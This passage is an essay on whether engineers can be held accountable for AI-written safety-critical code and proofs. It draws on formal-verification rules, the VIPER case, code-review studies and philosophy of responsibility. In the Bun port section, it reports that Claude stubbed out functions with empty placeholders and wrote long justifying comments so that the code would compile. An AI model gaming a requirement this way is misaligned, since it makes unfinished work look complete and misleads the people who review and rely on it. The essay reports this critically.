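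### The French rules for judging someone else's proof

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and Inria, a French research institute, have written rules for evaluators in a similar position. These evaluators work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of computer products, and may have to judge a Coq proof that a product's developers wrote. ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021) sets out duties for both evaluators and developers. Although the rules concern security and do not mention AI, Marian, the DER, could use most of them as a checklist.

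| What Marian checks | ANSSI's requirement | What she might find in the overspeed package |
|---|---|---|
| Checker version | Developers identify it; evaluators look for critical bugs that affect the proof | The proof uses a feature with a known soundness bug |
| Borrowed libraries | Developers supply them; evaluators review unfamiliar ones | An arithmetic library contains an unproved theorem |
| Saved proof files | Evaluators recheck all of them with a separate tool | An add-on altered a theorem after the first check |
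| Skipped steps | Developers may not use "admit" or "Admitted" | The AI system skipped the case of a restart at high speed |
| Axioms | Developers list them and use only approved ones; evaluators print what each key theorem depends on | An extra axiom contradicts the others |
| Assumptions about surroundings | Developers give an example that satisfies them | Two assumptions about the sensor contradict each other |
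| New categories of object | Developers prove that each has at least one member, or justify not doing so | Nothing can meet the definition of a "valid reading" |
| Readable statements | Developers add parentheses and justify automatic conversions | Lean or Coq groups the terms differently from what the engineer intended |

The separate tool matters because Coq normally trusts saved proof files without rechecking them. ANSSI tells evaluators to confirm that the tool's output includes the main theorems, since a successful run on the wrong files would be meaningless. Evaluators must fail the related part of the evaluation if the tool finds an inconsistency, and must report if it never finishes.

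The rule about categories guards against the subtle mistake of defining a category that nothing can belong to. ANSSI's example is a definition of a tree in which every tree must contain two smaller trees. There is no smallest tree to start from, so no tree can exist, and every claim about "all trees" is true. Similarly, if a specification defined a valid reading by two incompatible conditions, no reading could be valid, and every claim about "all valid readings" would be true.

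ANSSI's rule about assumptions would catch two contradictory ones, but it could miss the second overspeed theorem. The developers might treat the range from 0 to 3,200 as an assumption about the sensor and leave the three high readings in the theorem itself. A machine idling at 1,000 satisfies the assumption, so the developers could comply by giving it as the required example. Marian should therefore ask for an example that satisfies everything before the word "then". ANSSI also allows the example to be trivial and quite unlike the product, so the example is not evidence that an assumption is realistic.

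None of the rules for evaluators requires them to read the proof line by line. ANSSI explains that the individual steps are not crucial to trust, because the kernel verifies the complete proof at the end. It still expects developers to keep proofs readable, and suggests dividing any longer than about 100 lines. ANSSI's position partly supports Marian's leaving the steps to the checker, though it doesn't bind the FAA.

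### The argument that people must read proofs

Some computer scientists have doubted that a proof deserves much confidence if nobody reads it. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to each other, find simpler versions and use the result elsewhere. This tends to expose errors. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for a long and tedious proof about a program, and concluded that program proofs, "no matter how obtained", would not play the same role as proofs in mathematics. They added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications.

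Their essay annoyed people for decades. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalled that when a Harvard professor included it in a book of classic papers, a colleague complained of "polemical overreach". Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who had replied in a *Letter to the Editor* in 1979, later said it made some excellent observations. But he thought it had framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected too much of it.

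The main reply to De Millo and colleagues is that a machine can do the tedious reading. A proof checker is as reliable on line 40,000 as on line 1, and it can check the proof again after every change. Checking a proof is also generally much easier than finding one. If an AI system can easily rewrite the proof too, their objection about changing programs is much weaker.

De Millo and colleagues' point about social process still applies to the checker and the specification. People trust Lean's kernel partly because many of them use it, try to break it and publish what they find. The scrutiny that exposed the summer's embarrassing bugs is close to what De Millo and colleagues had in mind. An overspeed specification gets far less scrutiny. Perhaps five engineers at one company will read it, and the signer may be the only one of them with no stake in finishing on time.

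*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) takes the scepticism further and argues that automated proof hides trust behind "an uninspectable wall of software infrastructure". It lists the kernel, the compiler, the operating system and the AI model among the things a user must trust. It is right about the first three, but the signer has to worry about the AI model mainly if it also wrote the specification or might have found a way past the checker.

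### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

The British microprocessor VIPER shows what can happen when people rely on a proof without knowing what it covers. The Ministry of Defence's research establishment at Malvern designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. The designers planned from the start to have it formally verified, and Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the proofs.

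In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn describes several levels of a chip's design. The highest specified what each instruction should do. Below it, a second model divided each instruction into a sequence of events, and a third, the block model, described units such as the one that does arithmetic. The circuit of logic gates was below these. Cohn proved that the second model matched the highest, but both represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof did not show whether the chip could add. She worked out how the block model behaved but did not finish comparing it with the top level. To her knowledge, nobody had done a formal proof at or near the gate level, though one of the designers had checked the gates by simulation.

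Cohn also found minor errors in the two higher models. The actual chips did not seem to have them, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. But the proof was about the models, which had only an informal connection with the chips people could buy. Cohn also made a mistake when she translated a diagram into logic, swapping the names of two lines. She deduced plausible results from the faulty version and discovered the error only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

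Promotional material was less carefully worded. One advertisement offered a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and another claimed that the proof extended to the gates. Cohn wrote that the second claim could be called false, depending on what "proven" meant. She warned that people who took such claims as a guarantee against design failure could cause a catastrophe.

Teknis, an Australian company, was using VIPER in a A$12 million project to control railway signals and crossings. In July 1990 it threatened legal action for alleged misrepresentation against the ministry and Charter Technologies, which was licensed to sell the technology (Computer Weekly, relayed in Windley, 1990, *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*). The ministry responded that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words used". By then consultants to NASA had concluded that VIPER "has not been formally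 verified".

The dispute had reached the courts by the following May, when Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister, declined to comment further because of "current legal proceedings". He does not name the parties in Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. Carlisle said theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but that no errors had been found in its design. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

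Carlisle and Cohn could both have been right, because the errors she found were in the models. But an engineer signing for a railway crossing would have needed to know which models the proof compared, and could not have learned this from "proved" or "no errors found". Cohn wanted anyone who called a system verified to state the level of detail, the behaviour left out and the assumptions. For the overspeed software, a signer could defend a statement like this under questioning: "Source code revision F satisfies specification revision C, provided that readings are within 20 revolutions per minute of the true speed and each pass through the main loop takes at most 10 milliseconds. The proof does not cover the compiler, the start-up routine or the sensor driver."

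### Understanding the code, the claim and the evidence

A signer who says she understands the overspeed package could mean that she understands the code, the claim or the evidence. She understands the code if she knows how the program reaches its decisions and can predict what it will do in a situation nobody specified. She understands the claim if she knows what the theorem guarantees about the machine and when that guarantee no longer applies. For example, she can explain why the theorem is still true when a sensor fails and the rotor keeps spinning. She understands the evidence if she knows why anyone should believe the claim, including what the checker examined, which axioms it accepted and which tests cover the rest.

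A signer can understand the code, the evidence or the claim without understanding the other two. A programmer who has read all 12,000 lines may never have noticed that the theorem leaves out the true speed. A Lean specialist could vouch for every axiom without knowing whether 3,300 is a safe limit. California's test for a licensed engineer would expose ignorance of the decisions in the code, while the FAA's rule on substantiating data makes Marian responsible for understanding the evidence. Joan's opinion is mainly about the claim, but she needs some understanding of the code and the evidence to judge it.

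None of this requires anyone to follow 60,000 lines of proof, but the proof does not make the code irrelevant. When the loose wire turns every third reading into a zero, the theorem's condition is never met, so the software may trip, sound an alarm or do nothing without contradicting the proof. Marian could fully understand the claim and the evidence and still not know which will happen. She would have to test the software or read the code to find out.

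## How well people check code they did not write

Marian may have to read some of the overspeed software's 12,000 lines to find out what it does when a loose wire spoils every third reading. How much she learns will depend on how many hours she has and how many faults people notice in a program they did not write.

### Hours of reading

The classic figures for code-reading speed come from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how a team of about four people inspected a program. Each member first studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, and then the team went through it together at about 150. These rates are for systems programming, such as operating system code. They are 50 years old, but both are somewhat faster than the 100 lines an hour assumed earlier for Marian.

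For the overspeed code, each team member would need 96 hours to prepare and then 80 hours in meetings, or about 700 hours for the whole team. Most teams found fewer errors after two hours, so Fagan allowed at most two sessions a day, each of up to two hours. At that rate, the meetings alone would take 20 working days for the code and another 100 for the 60,000-line proof.

If programmers reworked more than 5% of the material after an inspection, Fagan wanted the team to inspect all of it again. In the overspeed code, 5% is 600 lines. If an AI system rewrote the whole program to correct one fault, the team would need another 20 days of meetings.

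The method also depended on the programmers being present. In a design inspection, the programmer who would write the code usually explained the design aloud, and the team found errors while listening. The prompter could not explain the overspeed software this way, because she made none of the choices in it.

Fagan reported that teams inspected application programs four to six times faster than systems programs. Teams at the insurer Aetna inspected the design and code of a COBOL program with 4,439 statements and caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months after the program went into use. But overspeed software must handle sensors, interrupted signals and deadlines in milliseconds, so the slower rate for systems programs is probably the better guide.

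Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. They concluded that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective review rate, but developers who kept to it found only somewhat more than half of the defects in their code. These developers already knew what they had meant to write, but a person signing off on code they did not write also has to work out what it was meant to do.

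A CMCrossroads article based on data from a company that sells review software puts the upper limit for code review at 400 to 500 lines an hour. According to the article, someone who gets through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The table shows how many hours one pass would take at each of these rates.

| Material | Lines | 150 an hour | 200 an hour | 500 an hour |
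|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overspeed code | 12,000 | 80 | 60 | 24 |
| Overspeed proof | 60,000 | 400 | 300 | 120 |
| Bun's source code before its port | 535,496 | 3,570 | 2,680 | 1,070 |
| Lines added by Bun's port | 1,009,272 | 6,730 | 5,050 | 2,020 |
| Proof about the xv6 operating system | about 1,600,000 | 10,670 | 8,000 | 3,200 |

The rates are for code, and a line of proof may take more or less time to follow. A signer can also rely on the checker to verify the steps of a proof, so the rows for proofs mainly show how long she would need if a regulator required her to follow the steps herself.

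Few developers spend much of their week reviewing code. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. They reported a median of about three hours of code review a week and a maximum of 16. At the median rate, one reading of the overspeed code would take half a year. A DER or an assessor could finish much sooner by setting aside whole weeks for the review, but somebody would have to pay for that time.

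### The Bun port

In May 2026 one engineer accepted responsibility for far more AI-written code than anyone could have read in the time available. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Developers download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the translation's success. But his account includes the failures and is unusually specific about what he checked.

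Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a translation guide. Claude also analysed how long the program needed each piece of memory, because memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes. Sumner read both the guide and the analysis, then tried the process on three files before having Claude translate all 1,448.

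At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code would release the same memory twice.

Sumner watched the work and read samples of the output. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

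Before Sumner merged the new version into the main code, Bun's whole test suite had to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. The tests are written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so the same tests worked on both. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. He also tried a number of commands by hand.

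He says he read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. Reading 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day, he could have read 44,000 lines in 11 days, or about 4% of what Claude added. At IBM's rate, he could have read a little over 1%. Claude's output peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute, and an inspection team working at IBM's rate would have needed more than eight hours to check one minute of that output.

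The port seems to have gone well. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then stopped) and says his team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

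Some of the regressions would have been very hard to catch by reading. Zig and Rust both let programmers write a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs the code inside the check. The Rust compiler keeps the version Claude used in test builds but removes the entire line from the program that users receive. In one place, that line also added a necessary file to a list, so the test build worked but the released program never added the file. The Zig and Rust code would have looked almost identical side by side.

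The same mistake in overspeed software could kill someone. Suppose one line sends the shutdown command and checks that the relay has accepted it. The machine shuts down in every test, but the compiler removes the line from the release build, so the installed controller never sends the command. An engineer who read all 12,000 lines could miss this unless she knew the language's rule for removing such lines.

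Another regression came from Claude using the number 64 where the original program used 2,048. Claude had left a comment saying that 64 was a stand-in until a later phase, and two AI reviewers were supposed to check every line, but the stand-in still got through. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A person reading that line would probably have stopped at the comment, but they would have had to reach it among a million other lines.

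A signer could use much of Sumner's process, but she should be careful about being as confident as he was. He had a working program to compare with the new one, a huge collection of tests, and five years' knowledge of the code. He estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well could have done the port by hand in about a year, so he might have satisfied North Carolina's requirement that an engineer be able to reproduce the output. The overspeed software has no earlier version to compare it with, and its worst faults might stay hidden until a sensor broke. Bun is downloaded millions of times a month, which gives its team many chances to hear about a crash.

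### Review at a company that doubled its output

Sumner was one exceptionally well-informed engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

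The company reached its goal in the tenth month. He et al. found that output per active developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level, based on the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
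| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| A reviewer wrote at least one comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A reviewer approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests across the company more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which at 150 lines an hour raises the time to review it from 14 minutes to 24. If the medians are a fair guide, each reviewer would have needed about three and a half times as many hours to read everything with the same care.

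Reviewers do not seem to have found the extra hours that a doubled queue required. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment does not prove that the reviewer didn't read the code, because good code may not need any. But it would be surprising if the code had improved that much just as the queue doubled.

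He and colleagues found little sign of damage. The share of merged changes that developers later undid did not increase. Authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the fortnight after an AI-authored change than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human reviewers alone had been stopping large numbers of obvious errors, their absence from a third of the changes would probably have caused visible problems.

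Stable rates are much weaker evidence that the remaining reviews were good. A reviewer who approves everything unread will produce a high merge rate. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose a company used to merge 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 were faulty, and developers noticed and reverted 10 of those. It now merges 2,000 a month, of which 60 are faulty, and developers notice and revert 20. The revert rate is 1% in both cases, but the number of hidden faults has risen from 10 a month to 40.

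These numbers are invented, and nothing in the company's data shows that this happened. But the data cannot rule it out, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A turbine operator also cares more about the number of faults than about the share of changes that are faulty. If a manufacturer doubles the number of changes to its overspeed software and the share of faulty ones stays the same, the machine gets twice as many faults.

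The stable revert rate has more than one possible explanation. The AI reviewers may have been about as good at catching errors as the people they replaced. Perhaps the people had never caught many errors, and their reviews had mostly helped them keep up with each other's work. Or the extra faults may not have surfaced yet. A safety assessor would judge AI review very differently under the first explanation than under the third, but she cannot tell from the revert rate which is right.

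### Do reviewers treat AI-written code differently?

Reviewers at the company neglected more code of every kind because there was so much of it. The records do not support the idea that they simply trusted AI-written code more. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

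*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection of projects, covering 224 organizations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the code, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific contributors caused it. Human comments per thousand lines also fell over the period.

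In open-source projects, where volunteers often maintain the code, review can be even less thorough. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Ideally, newcomers' changes would get more scrutiny, since newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

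*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it examined attracted more comments on average than human ones, though developers merged the agents' work faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. It also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review at all. These findings are compatible because reviewers can examine some AI-written changes closely and never open the rest.

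Comments are also a poor measure of how closely someone has checked the code. Rahman and colleagues describe research on 19,450 comments about agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, style and code organization, as well as whether the code worked. AI assistance may add to this tendency. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding that reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but no more serious ones. A reviewer of the overspeed code could leave thirty sensible comments about variable names and miss that a restart clears the shutdown signal.

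### Understanding the code one has accepted

A reviewer who finds no faults may still learn how the program works, and the signer needs that knowledge when someone questions her. Research is divided on whether AI erodes that knowledge. A paper by He and colleagues cites 2026 work by Martin-Lopez and others in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. The paper also cites a controlled experiment by Borg and others, in which developers extended code that other people had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain.

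These results could both be right. The developers who accept an AI system's code may understand it less well than if they had written it, while the next developers are no worse off because they would have had to learn it from scratch either way. The signer for the overspeed software is in the same position as the next developers. She would not have had an author's understanding of the code in either case, but she also has no author to ask about it.

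Extending a program is also an easier test than signing for it. A developer who adds a feature needs to understand only the parts it touches, and she can often find her mistakes by testing. Marian has to know what the software does in situations nobody has tested. She could add a warning light to the overspeed software without finding out how it handles a sensor that keeps sending an old reading.

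Some respondents to Dorner and colleagues' survey expected to spend far more time reading code and less time writing it. Dorner and colleagues note that developers might then check a finished solution without ever engaging closely with its details, though the survey paper does not claim that understanding has to decline. This would eventually matter for signers, because people learn to judge control software partly by writing it and seeing it fail. In twenty years, an industry that stopped training programmers this way might have plenty of reviewers, but fewer who know why a 50-millisecond delay should be questioned.

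The people who submit code can make it easier to understand. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, and most of what these reviewers wanted had little to do with whether AI had written the code. They wanted a change with a limited scope, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and an identifiable person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Rahman and colleagues point out that even a correct change can be hard to review. If the submitter doesn't explain the change, the reviewer has to work out the explanation herself.

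For the overspeed software, this could mean a page for each module that gives its purpose, the hazards it deals with, the alternatives an engineer considered and that engineer's name. Marian could read each page in minutes. She would still have to compare it with the code, particularly if an AI system had written the page, since a fluent explanation of the wrong program could mislead her more than no explanation. The survey also did not test whether reviewers find more faults when they get what they say they want.

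### Whether being accountable makes people check

Developers generally agree that people remain accountable for AI-written code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) draws on the 2025 writings of four early users of AI agents and a 2026 survey of a wider group of developers. People remained firmly accountable in both years, although agents were doing much more of the work by 2026. Some of Dorner and colleagues' respondents thought that companies would keep human reviewers partly to avoid lawsuits.

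Accountability does not guarantee careful checking. A company that fears lawsuits has a good reason to record a person's approval, but a weaker reason to care how long she spent on the review. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved changes under their own accounts, yet the number of silent approvals doubled. A signature can even lead everyone else to believe that someone is doing the checking, as QinetiQ's role as independent adviser may have in the Nimrod safety case.

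A DER should be more careful than a busy programmer. She can lose her appointment, and an injured passenger can sue her, whereas a programmer who approves a bad change to customer-support software can usually expect an awkward conversation and another pull request. The DER also has more time for each package and the right to refuse to sign. None of the studies of pull requests measures how much these differences matter.

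More accountability cannot make Marian read faster. If the manufacturer gives her one 40-hour week, she can read 6,000 lines at IBM's rate, which is half of the overspeed code and none of the proof. The threat of a lawsuit may stop her from wasting any of those hours, but she would still need another 40 to finish the code. The most useful effect of the threat might be to make her refuse to sign until she gets them.

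Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse. According to automation research cited by He and colleagues, people can come to rely too much on machines when they cannot keep up with what they are supposed to supervise. A tired reviewer is in that position when 40 changes are waiting and an AI tool has already approved them all.

A proof checker could encourage the same habit more subtly. The checker is almost always right about the steps of a proof, so a signer can reasonably trust it on those steps, but she may also come to trust it on matters it does not check. After forty packages in which the proof passed and nothing went wrong, she may spend less time on the assumptions of the forty-first, even though the earlier proofs are no evidence that this sensor's reading will stay within 20 revolutions per minute of the true speed.

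Approval from AI reviewers could have the same effect. Sumner found that separate copies of Claude caught real errors in each other's work. This suggests that one of Dorner and colleagues' respondents was too pessimistic in doubting that AI could usefully both write and review code ("the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it"). But the copies also let the stand-in number through, and a signer who knew only that two reviewers had approved every line would have had no reason to look for it.

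An employer or regulator could measure a signer's checking directly by planting faults in a copy of the software. Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults in the overspeed code without telling Marian where they are. She finds 12 of them and three real faults that nobody knew about. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, she has found about 60% of each, so there were probably about five real faults, about two of which remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, but unlike a merge rate, it depends on what she noticed.

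The estimate would be too optimistic if the planted faults were easier to spot than the real ones. It is simple to reverse a comparison or change 3,300 to 3,600, but much harder to plant the kind of fault that arises when nobody thought of a requirement, such as telling the software when a depot has fitted larger wheels to a train.

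## Whether accountability requires understanding

Even a careful reviewer misses faults, and a signer who cannot follow the work will presumably miss more of them. If the overspeed software fails and someone dies, the signer will have to explain her decision and may have to pay. It is harder to say whether she also deserves blame, because ignorance is normally an excuse. Applied to Marian, the DER, the argument for excusing her runs as follows:

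1. It is fair to blame a signer for a fault only if she could have known about it when she signed.
2. A signer who cannot understand the work could not have known about its faults.
3. Marian cannot understand AI-written software with a 60,000-line proof.
4. So it is not fair to blame Marian for a fault in it.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth. The first is close to ordinary opinion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, John presses a button that starts a treadmill with Mary on it, and she falls. On a first analysis, John is to blame only if he was aware of what pressing the button would do, or if his ignorance was his own fault. Under the first step, people can blame Marian for a fault she merely could have known about, which is a stricter standard than the one applied to John.

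Marian would not need to be certain either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports that philosophers usually analyse awareness and foresight as true belief rather than knowledge. If Marian correctly believed that a broken sensor would disable the software, she could not excuse herself by saying she had no proof.

### Accepting that nobody is to blame

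*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn create such gaps, because a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what to expect, so she takes over control and responsibility. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

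This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules. Matthias imagined an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He thought it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not have predicted this. He also discussed programs written by simulated evolution. The programmer does not know the exact code of such a program and cannot check it for errors, which is close to the prompter's position.

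Matthias considered a kind of sign-off and dismissed it. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. The "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify the diagnoses and take responsibility for them, but he wrote that nobody would need the machines if an expert were available for every one.

This is a weak objection to sign-off for the overspeed software. The pathologist would have to check diagnoses for as long as the clinic used the machine, whereas Marian checks one program once, and it can then run on hundreds of turbines. The code also doesn't change after she approves it, and an engineer can read it. A defender of Matthias could reply that he also counted supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic, and that few manufacturers will pay a team for 700 hours of inspection. But a manufacturer that could have paid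 for the inspection and chose not to is responsible for the result.

After a fatal accident, people usually blame someone, and they may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people who take the blame for systems they barely controlled. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

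At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

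Elish argues that designers, managers and regulators shared control and escaped attention. A moral crumple zone is therefore misplaced blame, whereas a responsibility gap is a lack of anyone to blame. A DER could easily become a moral crumple zone, because the form carries her name but not those of the managers who set her deadline. Tesla suggested a similar kind of sign-off in 2015, in which drivers would "sign off" on a self-driving car's lane changes by clicking the turn signal.

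Marian has much more control than Elish's operators had, which counts against treating her as a crumple zone. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes between their speed sensors freezing and the crash. Their stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Marian has days or weeks to decide, and she may refuse to sign.

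But she controls only her own approval. If the manufacturer gives her a week for a month's work, then tells reporters after an accident that a federal designee approved the software, it shifts some of its managers' blame onto her. This can happen even if she was careless too. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, but complains that the public looked no further. She contrasts them with the technicians who ran the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported those accidents, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

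### Blaming the decision to sign

A drunk driver may be unable to see a pedestrian in time, but few people would excuse him, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace his responsibility back to that earlier choice. The same reasoning can apply to choices made much earlier. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes a passage about a man whose decision followed inevitably from his character. According to the passage, he is accountable for the decision only if his earlier choices helped to make him the man he was. An engineer who gave up reading code years ago and can no longer recognize a fault might be to blame for that inability.

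Tracing moves Marian's blame from the fault in the software to her decision to sign. She may have had no way to know about the fault, but she could have known that she did not understand the evidence, and the FAA forbids her to sign until she understands it. So the first step of the argument is false as it stands, because it can be fair to blame a signer for a fault she could not have known about if she was to blame for being unable to know.

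Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is a person's own fault. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to find out more, while attributionists hold that they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, thinks the volitionist version of tracing defines control too narrowly. On his alternative, culpability depends roughly on whether people had the capacity to know better, even if it never occurred to them to use it.

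These views differ on whether Marian is to blame if a long run of sound packages has made her so complacent that she no longer thinks to check the assumptions. A volitionist would have to excuse her, unless she had earlier decided to be less careful and known it was wrong. An attributionist would ask whether she had stopped caring about the passengers, and she may care about them a great deal. Rudy's view suits sign-off better than either, because automation bias can make conscientious people stop checking without deciding to, even when, like Marian, they have the training and time to check.

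A few philosophers would excuse nearly everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describe Levy's view that even people who act against their better judgement are not blameworthy. Even if Levy is right, Marian has no special excuse, because the view would also excuse an engineer who knowingly approved a cracked rotor.

A more awkward problem is that tracing may put every possible signer at fault. If no one can understand the package, anyone who signs for it is at fault, and the duty to understand becomes a ban on AI-written software. Matthias thought society could not do without machines that learn. That may be true of elevators in a 90-floor building, but engineers can write overspeed software themselves, so a ban would cost the manufacturer money without leaving the turbine unprotected. The more hopeful reply is that a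 signer does not need to understand everything.

### Relying on other people's understanding

People often know about things they do not understand because someone else has told them, but the second step of the argument assumes that they cannot. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that relying on others in this way can be rational. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a man that laetrile, a supposed cancer drug, does not work. He has not seen the studies and could not judge them if he had. Hardwig argued that he still has good reason to believe her if he has good reason to think that she has done the necessary research. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

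Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many would not have known how their coauthors arrived at a given number in the paper. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does.

Marian could therefore rely on a turbine engineer for the limit of 3,300 revolutions per minute and on a Lean specialist for the list of axioms. She should first make sure that each has looked into the matter. Hardwig also thought a layman could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert with an interest in the outcome, so Marian should be warier if the Lean specialist's bonus depends on the delivery date.

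Hardwig holds that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Marian trusts the Lean specialist, who ran the checker but has not read the proof either. No person has written or followed the proof, so the chain seems to end without reaching anyone who knows why the theorem is true.

For the proof, there is a good answer to this, because some people do understand the checker's kernel and can explain why a statement it accepts follows from the axioms. The specialist relies on them and treats the checker's result as a chemist treats a reading from a well-tested instrument. Hardwig's physicists also ran their measurements through computers. But for the choices in the code, the chain of reliance leads to the prompter, who did not make them, so it must include an engineer who has studied the code.

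Hardwig also claimed that the case for a statement is no stronger after a layman learns that an expert has evidence for it, because the evidence itself has not changed. If so, a signer who only defers to others gives the passengers someone to hold accountable but no further reason to think the turbine is safe. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects the idea that the layman has no evidence of his own. Even on Almassi's view, passengers gain more from a signer who has compared the specification with the machine than from one who has only collected assurances.

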